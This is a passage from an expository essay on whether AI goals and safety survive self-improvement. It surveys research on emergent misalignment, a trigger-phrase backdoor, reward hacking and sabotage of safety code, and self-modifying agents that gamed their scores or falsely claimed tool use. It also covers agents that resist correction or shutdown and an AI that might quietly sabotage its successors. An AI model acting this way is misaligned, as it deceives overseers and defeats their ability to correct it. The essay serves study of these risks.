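Goertzel doubted in his 2010 essay that anyone could do the same for a general AI. He noted that a proof about a physical machine relies on the current laws of physics, which scientists may revise, and that "safe" has no exact mathematical definition. He also expected any highly intelligent system on affordable hardware to be partly unpredictable, and said that his own design for an AI that might provably keep its goals would need an unfeasible amount of computing power. The lack of a definition looks like the most serious of these obstacles today. The makers of an operating system can specify exactly what it should do when a program asks for memory, but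 nobody can specify "harmless to people" that way. Another difficulty is that nobody designed the billions of weights in a trained model to make a proof about them possible, and neither this nor the missing definition has much to do with Rice's theorem.

### How easily trained behaviour shifts

As an alternative to proof, Goertzel proposed building early AI systems and studying their ethics by experiment. Researchers can now do something similar by taking a model that behaves well, training it a little further, and measuring how much its behaviour changes.

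In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. The examples contained nothing about people, power or ethics. On a selected set of open questions about other subjects, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none.

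Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the shift came more from what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote the code than from the code itself. Another model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and it almost never gave hostile answers without the phrase. Someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have judged it safe. This bears on Belrose and Pope's point about subtle signs, because it shows that a network can learn a sharp change of behaviour when its training data rewards one, though not that a network would develop one without such data.

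It takes very little to produce the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. In one larger model, changing just one of the network's many matrices along a single direction was enough.

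Further training can reverse misalignment just as quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on good examples. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to zero after 30 training steps, which used 120 examples in all. In the August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, half an hour of training also reduced each of ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models.

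Safe behaviour probably doesn't require an exact setting of billions of weights, since 120 examples were enough to restore it and training on secure code didn't disturb it. The safe region around these models seems wide in most directions, but its edge is close in a few. Anyone who trains a model on sloppy work could easily cross that edge without meaning to.

The results also affect the earlier calculation, which assumed that a goal had twenty independent parts, each with a 90% chance of being right, and gave a 12% chance of getting them all right. In these models the parts tend to change together, so training on insecure code also changed what the model said about human freedom. If the twenty parts were always either all right or all wrong, the chance of getting them all right would be 90%, but any failure would affect all twenty.

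*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn from examples to give bad medical advice and nothing worse, but only if the training also penalises changes in its other answers. Without that penalty, training produces general misalignment, which fits the examples more efficiently and is more stable when the researchers disturb the weights. Both kinds of network exist, but the search is much more likely to find the generally misaligned kind. The paper also reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment.

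In all these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples on purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes a case closer to an accident. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training restored good behaviour in chat-like conversations, but some of the misalignment remained when the model worked on tasks as an agent. So a quick recovery measured on a set of questions, like the one at OpenAI, may be incomplete.

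Changing the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. The model cheated as much as ever, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The tasks and rewards stayed the same, so the new wording changed what the model learned from them. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to steer the search, but a developer who didn't know about the effect could easily steer it badly.

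### From trained models to programs that improve themselves

None of these models was improving itself. In the experiments, people chose the examples, noticed the bad behaviour and decided to reverse it. Yampolskiy describes a self-improving system that uses its own scientific skill to engineer and test its replacement, so the search favours whatever that system tests for. If it keeps every change that raises its score on useful work, it will keep the ones that also make it less safe. The 120 examples that would repair the damage help only if someone looks for the damage and wants to repair it. Cheating on a test can also raise a score, and MacDiarmid's experiment shows that a model may learn other bad behaviour along with the cheating.

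All these models had first learned from human writing, which is full of helpful, careless and malicious characters. This is probably why a few examples can move a model so far in either direction, since they only have to select a character it has already learned. A successor that learned mostly by trial and error, or worked on a different principle, might have no such characters to select. Its safe region could have a different shape, and the commenter's 20% for a network trained on human text wouldn't apply.

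These experiments tested weak systems, so they can't show how many programs would behave well until they had real power and then stop. Each experiment also followed only one or two rounds of training, while a program that keeps rewriting itself could go through thousands and could drift in any of them.

The experiments are a better guide to the start of a runaway than to its later stages. The first successors that AI builds on its own will probably still be language models, trained on human text by methods much like today's, because those are the systems companies now use to automate their research. For such models, the evidence suggests that people can reach the set of safe programs and can also leave it by accident. The evidence becomes less relevant with each generation that changes how the next one learns.

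## Whether goals survive when a program rewrites itself

A program that rewrites itself would choose its own changes, unlike the models in those experiments, and it might choose changes that preserve its goals. If it can do that, a safe first system should stay safe.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The standard argument that goals will last comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost any advanced AI system will protect its utility function, the rule that scores each outcome by how much the system wants it. An agent judges the predicted results of its actions by its present goals. Changing those goals would produce a future agent that works for something else, which is nearly always bad by the present goals.

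Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would destroy what it now wants to keep. Even a harmless change can look bad when judged by an agent's current goals. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

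Omohundro thinks an agent that can rewrite itself would want to improve itself but would be very careful about it. A faster algorithm would benefit it for the rest of its existence, but a slight, accidental change to its goals would do harm for just as long. So it would study itself before changing anything. If its designers had left its goals implicit in complicated code, it would also try to write them down explicitly so that later versions couldn't misinterpret them.

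He allows three exceptions, which he considers odd. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as having a utility function that always equals zero. It might delete a rarely used part of a very large utility function to save storage. Or it might give itself a real desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself, and show this to its rivals to deter them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds the case of agents under pressure. A system that expects someone to shut it down might accept new goals that keep part of the old ones, and a poor one might take payment to promote a company's products. Such threats and pressure would be common if several capable AIs competed, so goals might be less stable in that situation than if a single AI led.

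The argument gives an agent a reason to keep its goals but doesn't show that it can keep them. It also assumes that the agent predicts the consequences of its actions and judges them by its current goals, and someone could build an agent that doesn't.

### Judging the future by present goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out which agents behave as Omohundro expects. In their model, an agent can replace its utility function, or its whole way of choosing actions, every time it acts. They deliberately overestimated what a real system could do, so that an agent that behaves well in the model has turned down every possible opportunity to change itself.

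Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward when it wins, and its designers want it to look for good moves. But the interface has a bug, and by typing a certain command the AI can replace its utility function with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Suppose it expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it leaves its goals alone, and only 5 if it stops caring about winning. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

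| Agent | Assumes its later moves will come from | Scores the future by | Score with the command | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | present or future way of playing | future goals | 100 | 60 |
| Ignorant | present way of playing | present goals | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | future way of playing | present goals | 5 | 60 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Afterwards it has no reason to play well. In the worst case it cares only about surviving so that nobody can restore its old goals, but it might instead not mind being switched off, and the theory doesn't determine which. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it doesn't realise that the command will affect how it plays, so it may rewrite itself by accident or damage its own circuits. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goals alone.

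Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. No matter how it breaks ties between equally good options, every later version serves the original goals as well as the original would have. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one of the best strategies avoids self-modification, so an agent might still have picked one that didn't.

The proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows exactly what each rewrite will do. Everitt and colleagues name the second assumption as the next one to relax, and it is the hardest to meet for a system made of billions of learned weights. The guarantee also covers only situations the agent reaches. A rewritten version may behave badly in situations its predecessor ruled out, which is safe only if the predecessor was right that they would not occur. An agent that leaves its goals alone may still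 cheat, for instance by making the chess program report wins that never happened.

The realistic agent would also be the hardest for people to correct. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to change it. If they built it to change its goals as it learns what they want, it would prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. Protecting goals is therefore useful only if the first goals were good enough to keep. Christiano's corrigible agent is meant to avoid this problem by wanting its overseers to be able to correct it, but that desire has to survive every rewrite.

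### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, a program that could rewrite itself only if it proved that the rewrite would help. The machine described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, statements assumed to be true, which describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function, and whatever people know about its surroundings.

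The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now will bring more utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it goes on searching and may find a better rewrite. A proof that switching now is best must therefore also show that it isn't worth waiting for one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the machine's resources and the way it started its search.

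The machine evaluates every rewrite by the utility function in its axioms, so it resembles the realistic agent and should keep its goals. It would keep bad goals too. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain signal arrives from outside. A machine with that goal could search for a proof that it should take control of whatever sends the signal.

The design's main weakness is that it has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and a real machine would run out of time and memory long before it reached that limit. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, who thinks people would be little better off than the machine when no proof exists. But people often improve programs by testing them, without proofs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential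 Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that working systems inspired by the Gödel machine also use tests instead of proofs, relying on statistical checks or benchmark scores. These tests can miss a change in goals that a proof would have ruled out.

### The Löbian obstacle

Using proof to check a successor program also runs into a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it for any system of logic at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can prove X.

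Löb's theorem implies that a system can't prove that everything it proves is true, unless its proofs are worthless. Suppose the system could prove "if this system can prove that 0 equals 1, then 0 equals 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then also prove that 0 equals 1.

Now suppose that an agent, A, acts only on proof and wants to build a cleverer successor, B:

1. A takes an action only after proving, in a system of logic T, that the action is safe.
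2. B will follow the same rule and use the same system T.
3. A can't work out in advance everything B will do. If it could, it wouldn't need B.
4. A can prove that B will act only when T proves the action safe.
5. To conclude that B will be safe, A also needs to prove "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe" for every action B might consider.
6. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this for a given action only if T already proves that action safe. If A could prove it for every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones.

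So A can't approve B, even though B reasons exactly as A does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. It applies equally to an agent that edits its own code, because, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, the agent can't even affirm that its reasoning before the edit was sound.

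A partial fix is to give A a stronger system of logic, with an extra axiom that whatever T proves is true, so that A can trust a successor that uses T. But that successor can trust only an agent with a system weaker than T, so each generation reasons less powerfully than the one before, and the chain eventually ends.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* restricts what the successor may do. If B only thinks and A still takes the actions, A only has to accept B's conclusions one at a time, as B reaches them, rather than approve all of B's future judgements at once. The paper does this with a notion weaker than truth, which it calls assertibility. For a self-modifying program, this could mean that it can't change some parts of its code. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, similarly suggested keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed and letting everything beneath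 it become very capable. Both approaches give up some possible improvements, and someone has to make sure that the fixed part doesn't change.

Another approach is to change the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. These logics become inconsistent once they include sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. Nobody has built a self-improving system on either one.

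### Trust without proof

The most promising solution may be to stop requiring certainty. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would keep their goals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers the first sketches of a proof. In the paper, a property "tiles" if an agent that has it doesn't want to change it, as one tile repeats across a floor.

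Their agents choose the actions they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in one huge calculation. If the agent's reward depends only on what it does, and not on how its code is written, then modifying itself could achieve no more than choosing the right responses from the start, so it has no reason to prefer doing so. But the original difficulty was trusting a successor whose choices the agent can't foresee, and this agent never has to do that.

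In a more realistic case, the agent decides one action at a time and doesn't know what it will choose later, only that it will choose by the same rule. Demski and colleagues show that this agent still never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent. They assume, among other things, that each rewrite changes the agent's response to just one situation and can't trigger further rewrites, which a self-improving program would violate. They also assume that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

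They hope to replace these assumptions with a theory of agents that have limited time to think, but they expect even the next results to be "woefully unrealistic". An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to have weakened some of them already. Even if a tiling theorem showed that an agent doesn't want to change its goals, the agent's rewrites might not do what it intends.

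The Löbian obstacle need not stop a practical AI from rewriting itself. People hire assistants and install software based on evidence rather than proof, and an AI could judge its rewrites the same way. The obstacle matters to anyone who wants a guarantee that lasts through an unlimited number of rewrites. Without one, each rewrite carries some chance of error.

### When a better score costs the ability to learn

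A rewrite can also leave an agent's goals intact but damage its ability to learn. The 2025 paper *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* proves that this can happen even if every rewrite immediately improves the agent's performance.

The result depends on capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns a learner could fit. A straight line can pass through any two points at different horizontal positions, but usually not through ten. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten such points, even if their heights are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve will predict an eleventh. An agent that rewrites itself to fit its current data better has a reason to keep adding adjustable numbers.

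An agent that rewrites itself keeps a guarantee of reliable learning that holds for any data if and only if a single fixed limit on capacity covers every model that it could reach by rewriting. If capacity can grow without limit, a series of apparently useful rewrites can leave the agent unable to learn a task that it could learn before. The agent could protect itself by refusing any rewrite that would take its capacity over a fixed limit, even if the rewrite would improve its score.

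A system that loses the guarantee may still learn well, because the guarantee covers the worst possible data, and ordinary training usually finds networks that do more than memorise their examples. The result therefore shows that measured gains don't by themselves protect a system's ability to learn, but it doesn't show how often self-improving systems would lose that ability. The loss would matter most for safety in an agent that was still supposed to be learning what people want.

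### What a small error rate does over many rewrites

Suppose that each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of turning a safe program into an unsafe one, independently of the others, and that no rewrite ever makes an unsafe program safe again. The chance that the program is still safe after *n* rewrites is 0.999*ⁿ*. That is about 90% after 100 rewrites, 50% after 700, 37% after 1,000, and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

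Yudkowsky wanted goals that would survive a billion rewrites. For a 90% chance of that, the risk of losing the goals in each rewrite would have to be below about one in 9.5 billion. Testing couldn't establish such a low rate, since even 95% confidence would take some 28 billion independent trials without a failure, so people who expect very long chains of rewrites want proofs.

Repair changes the result completely. Suppose that each rewrite has a 1% chance of making a safe program unsafe, ten times as high as before, but also a 9% chance of making an unsafe program safe again. If *s* is the share of chains that are safe now, the share after the next rewrite is

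*s′* = 0.99*s* + 0.09(1 − *s*)

The share of safe chains stops changing when losses equal repairs, at 0.09 ÷ (0.01 + 0.09), or 90%. If all chains begin safe, 93% are safe after ten rewrites and very close to 90% after fifty. Without repair, a 1% risk per rewrite would leave about one chain in 23,000 safe after 1,000 rewrites.

In this model, whether the first system was safe eventually stops mattering. Even if every chain began unsafe, 90% would be safe at any one time in the long run. But nearly every chain becomes unsafe at some point during 1,000 rewrites, and stays that way for about eleven rewrites on average. If an unsafe system can do irreversible harm in that time, the 90% figure offers little reassurance.

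The most important assumption is that people or programs can still repair a system after it becomes unsafe. If one loss in ten is permanent, perhaps because the system hides the fault or resists correction, and the other numbers stay the same, the share of safe chains falls to about 37% after 1,000 rewrites and about 1% after 5,000. The 37% figure is close to the result for a 0.1% risk with no repair. Over a long chain, the rate of permanent losses matters far more than the rate of ordinary mistakes.

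Human overseers might keep repairing the system as long as they can find its faults and it allows the repairs. Omohundro argues that a capable agent has a reason to refuse them. The realistic agent in Everitt's model protects whatever goals it has, so once its goals are wrong, the chance of repair drops towards zero.

The chance of loss might fall as well, because an improving system should get better at checking its own rewrites. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth with every rewrite, about 90% of chains stay safe forever without repair. But the skill that lets a system keep good goals would also let it keep bad ones. If the chances of loss and repair both fall to zero at the same time, each system keeps the goals it had at that moment. People would then have to find and fix any faults before the system learned to protect its goals.

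### Whether an AI would refuse to improve itself

An AI that understood these risks might decide not to take them. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024). He argues that if people have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals differ from theirs, so does any AI considering building one.

Suppose people reward an AI for making paperclips, and in training it comes to care about bending metal. It then trains a better successor with the same reward rule. The successor finds that casting is quicker than bending and comes to care about casting. People who want paperclips would see this as an improvement, but to the first AI, the successor is a failure and a rival for metal. The first AI could copy the reward rule, because people wrote it down, but it can't copy just its real goal if that goal is spread across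 billions of weights that it can't interpret.

Goals do drift from rewards in this way. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a game that rewarded only opening chests and always had more chests than keys. When researchers moved the AI to a version with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

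Salib thinks an AI's willingness to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and passing on its goals reliably. He expects the easiest to come first. Most people can follow the argument that a powerful AI might have the wrong goals, few can build a better AI, and nobody knows how to align one reliably. An AI would therefore see the danger before it could improve itself, and would hold off until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people time to solve alignment first. If passing on goals were easier than self-improvement, AIs wouldn't pause, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

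Critics replied that many improvements, such as running the same weights on faster chips, don't change an AI's goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, but thinks people would notice an AI building a chip factory and that a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. He is more worried about copies. If an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, an exact copy has the same goal for itself, and the two compete.

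The critics seem to be right about this, at least early on. An AI doesn't need a factory if it can rent existing chips, and it could make copies that delete themselves once they finish a task. Ord's efficiency explosion consists only of running more copies of the same researcher. Caution about goals would therefore do little to stop that kind of loop, though the search for more efficient software might require risky changes.

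They also pointed out that an AI with a simple goal might find it easier to pass on. It could perhaps check that a successor still wanted paperclips, while an AI with something like human values would have far more to check. Caution would then hold back the AIs people would most like to see succeed. This argument holds for a goal written as a formula, but it is less clear for a learned goal, because a desire for paperclips may be as hard to find in a network's weights as a desire for justice.

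The most important reply is that an AI that can secure its own goals isn't necessarily safe for people. Once it has learned to pass its goals on, it no longer has a reason to hold back from rewriting itself, and learning this doesn't make the goals any better. Salib's reassurance is compatible with this reply, because he sees the pause as extra time for people. He warns that they could waste it by building superhuman AI themselves.

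An AI might also decide that refusing to build a successor is riskier than building one. If it expects its developers to replace it anyway, it would do better with a successor that shares most of its goals than with one that shares none. Omohundro describes a similar case, in which systems accept altered goals to avoid being shut down. People who build AI despite fearing it often reason much the same way about their competitors.

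By late 2026 progress hadn't levelled off, and Claude was writing most of the code merged at Anthropic, the company that trains its successors. Salib's prediction concerns AIs that have long-term goals of their own and can act on them, so this isn't a fair test of it. People still decide when to train the next model, and today's systems mostly help when someone asks. If a future system did object, it could refuse openly or, as Salib describes, quietly add bugs or spoil the data. Researchers would then have to work out whether it was protecting people from a dangerous successor or only protecting its own goals.

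## What self-modifying programs have done in experiments

Researchers have been building programs that modify themselves since about 1980. None has run away, and none was built to protect long-term goals of its own. But they provide some evidence on whether improvements build on one another and whether a program that keeps changing itself still does what its makers wanted.

### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford to overcome a limit of his earlier program, AM. AM explored mathematics with a fixed set of rules of thumb, and it found little of interest once it reached subjects those rules didn't suit. Lenat wanted EURISKO to discover rules the way AM had discovered mathematics.

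EURISKO stored each rule as a record with separate entries for when it applied, what it recommended and how much it was worth. Some rules were about other rules. For example, if a rule usually failed but occasionally did very well, EURISKO might write a narrower version, test it, and adjust its worth based on the results.

EURISKO's best-known success came in 1981 at a tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. Its fleet won, and another won the following year after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat, its creator, reviewed the program's results each morning and steered its search, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. The game also suited EURISKO unusually well, because a computer can simulate a battle to find out which fleet is better. It is much harder to test whether a new rule will help to find further rules, and designing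 good fleets did not make EURISKO better at that.

EURISKO didn't always work as intended. One of its rules rose to almost the highest possible worth rating, and Lenat found that it had just been adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed part of the stall to the way programs represent ideas. AM stored its mathematical concepts as short pieces of code in the language Lisp, where a small change often produces another meaningful concept. Rules of thumb are much longer in Lisp, and a small change to one usually produces nonsense. EURISKO's records reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Lenat concluded that the program had too little knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

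In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky treated EURISKO as a real case of recursion that stalled, and he thought it lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson preferred Lenat's own lesson, that a clever design matters less than people think and that AI learned slowly because it knew so little. The stall fits either explanation, since a program lacking insight or knowledge would run out of good changes to make.

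### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models supply much of the knowledge that EURISKO lacked. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-modifying program built around a language model. The program only has to test whether a change to its own code helps, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine had to prove that the change would help.

The program is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that tells the model how to work. This code includes the agent's instructions and its tools for reading and editing files. The agent can rewrite the code but not the model. Each round has four steps:

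1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. That agent's records of its own test results go to a language model, which proposes a new feature. The agent then adds the feature to its own code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test, which starts with ten tasks and gets longer if it does well.
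4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were practical. For instance, the first agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, while later ones could replace a few lines. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

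The team then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These Polyglot scores come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from those for the full test:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
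| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The row in which the first agent does all the rewriting bears most directly on Good's fourth premise, that an improved machine is better at making the next improvement. In that version, the agents get better at coding, but the agent that rewrites them stays the same. They still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. The rest of the full system's gain, roughly two-fifths, appeared only when improved agents did the rewriting. Improved agents also produced fewer broken agents, with 51% of the full system's new agents still able to edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the rewriting.

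This is weak evidence of compounding. The team repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7%, but reported no repeats for the reduced versions. The result also doesn't show that gains stay the same size from one generation to the next, which Good's premise requires. The best agent's lineage has fewer than eighty generations, even though there were eighty rounds, because the archive branches and that agent descends from only some of the others. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer one.

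The archive clearly mattered, because it let the system go back to an older agent after a bad change, or persist with one that had become temporarily worse. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored below their own parents. A self-improving program that exists in only one copy would have no older version to go back to, so one bad change could spoil everything that came after.

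Because the system chose agents by their test scores, the agents might have learned the tests rather than how to write better code. The team checked this by running the finished agents with other models and on other tests. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent. It also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot. The agent that developed on Polyglot transferred less well. When run with either of two Claude models instead of the one it had developed with, it beat the first agent on Polyglot by little more than one point. So some of the improvements were general, but others helped mainly with one model.

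The team ran the agents in isolation with strict time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour. But in a separate run, some agents gamed their scores. The model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and the team asked the system to fix this, scoring each agent from 0 to 2. One agent reached 1.67 legitimately. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes, by satisfying the measure without fixing the fault. This happened more often when the agents could see the code that scored them. EURISKO's self-crediting rule had done much the same more than forty years earlier. In both cases, the program's only measure of its own success was a number it could influence.

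### Later systems and the size of their gains

Several successors choose more carefully which agent to modify. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well all its descendants do, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can learn from several tasks at once, or from how an agent in another lineage tackled the same task.

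The published scores are impressive, but they don't show that self-improvement got stronger between 2025 and 2026. On one set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% and the Mendel Gödel Machine, which also solved 93.3% of Polyglot, solved 78.3%. These systems use different language models, and a better model raises the score whether or not the agent has improved itself.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), who collected those scores in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, also ran a fairer comparison. Every method started from the same agent, used the same number of test evaluations, and was scored at the end on tasks that had not been used in the search. They ran each method twelve times. One method was based on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and another, their own, predicted how useful a change would be before testing it.

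With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Polyglot, the starting agent solved 57.4% of the tasks, the Huxley-Gödel method 64.0% and the new method 65.2%. With the older GPT-4o, they solved 22.0%, 25.7% and 28.4%. Across two models and two tests, the best method gained between four and eight points over the starting agent. The starting agent already ran its own tests and tried again after a failure, so it may have had fewer easy improvements left than the first Darwin agent.

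Much of the gain in these results comes from trying many small changes and keeping a good one, though compounding over longer chains of changes does seem to add something. Before its main search, the new method tries 96 changes, none more than two steps from the starting agent. With Claude on Polyglot, the best of these scored 60.6%, and that improvement was about 40% of the total gain. Across all four combinations of model and test, the share ranged from just over a quarter to about two-thirds. The true share could be higher, because Darzi and colleagues picked the best change using only 16 tasks.

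All of these systems have a part that the agent can't change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is the procedure, written by people, that runs the archive and picks the next parent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that newer systems called Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, which brings them closer to what Yudkowsky meant by recursion. They still need some outside standard for judging whether an edit helped. In their review of the field, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. When a language model only criticises and revises its own answers, it stops improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, it often makes its reasoning worse.

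### When the improvements reach the model

A coding agent with a fixed model can improve only as far as that model allows. To improve further, it has to make the next model better or cheaper to train. Two projects have taken a step toward this.

In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made the code that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training 23% faster on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so an AI system had improved the process that produces its successors. Because a matrix multiplication is either right or wrong, there was little room to score well without doing the task.

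The gain was small, though. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as estimated earlier, ordinary research improves efficiency by 1% in a little over three days. The DeepMind team called the gains moderate and said that using them to produce a better AlphaEvolve takes months.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a much smaller version of this loop. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Karpathy left the agent running for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, and these also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

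Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, so the result shows that an agent can find improvements an expert missed. It doesn't show compounding, because the agent was a commercial model far more capable than the one it trained, and it was no better at research after two days than at the start. The five-minute test also favours changes that help quickly. Karpathy chose that test as the measure of improvement, and the agent couldn't change it.

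### What happens to safety as agents change

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured whether agents remain safe as they improve, which none of the projects above set out to do. It found that safety often declined even when nobody was trying to corrupt the agent.

In one test, a coding agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its underlying model didn't change. Before the three rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. Afterward, with its notes available, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%.

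In another test, an automatic search improved the sequence of steps that an agent followed on coding tasks. The agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% with the winning design, even though the design looked harmless. It made three separate attempts and then combined them, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had learned to do. The final step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request tends to be the most dangerous.

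The decline can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned that refunds bring good ratings, and its behaviour had collapsed. It was still following its feedback, but the feedback no longer matched what the business wanted.

Shao and colleagues also found that agents wrote or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. There is no comparable figure for agents that don't make tools, so this doesn't show that self-modification made the agents more careless.

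*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents based on seven models that learned only from harmless tasks. All seven became less safe on all three of the study's tests. The share of harmful web browser requests that the agents carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the remembered experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, close to where they had started. The increase therefore came from what the agents remembered, not from having more text to read.

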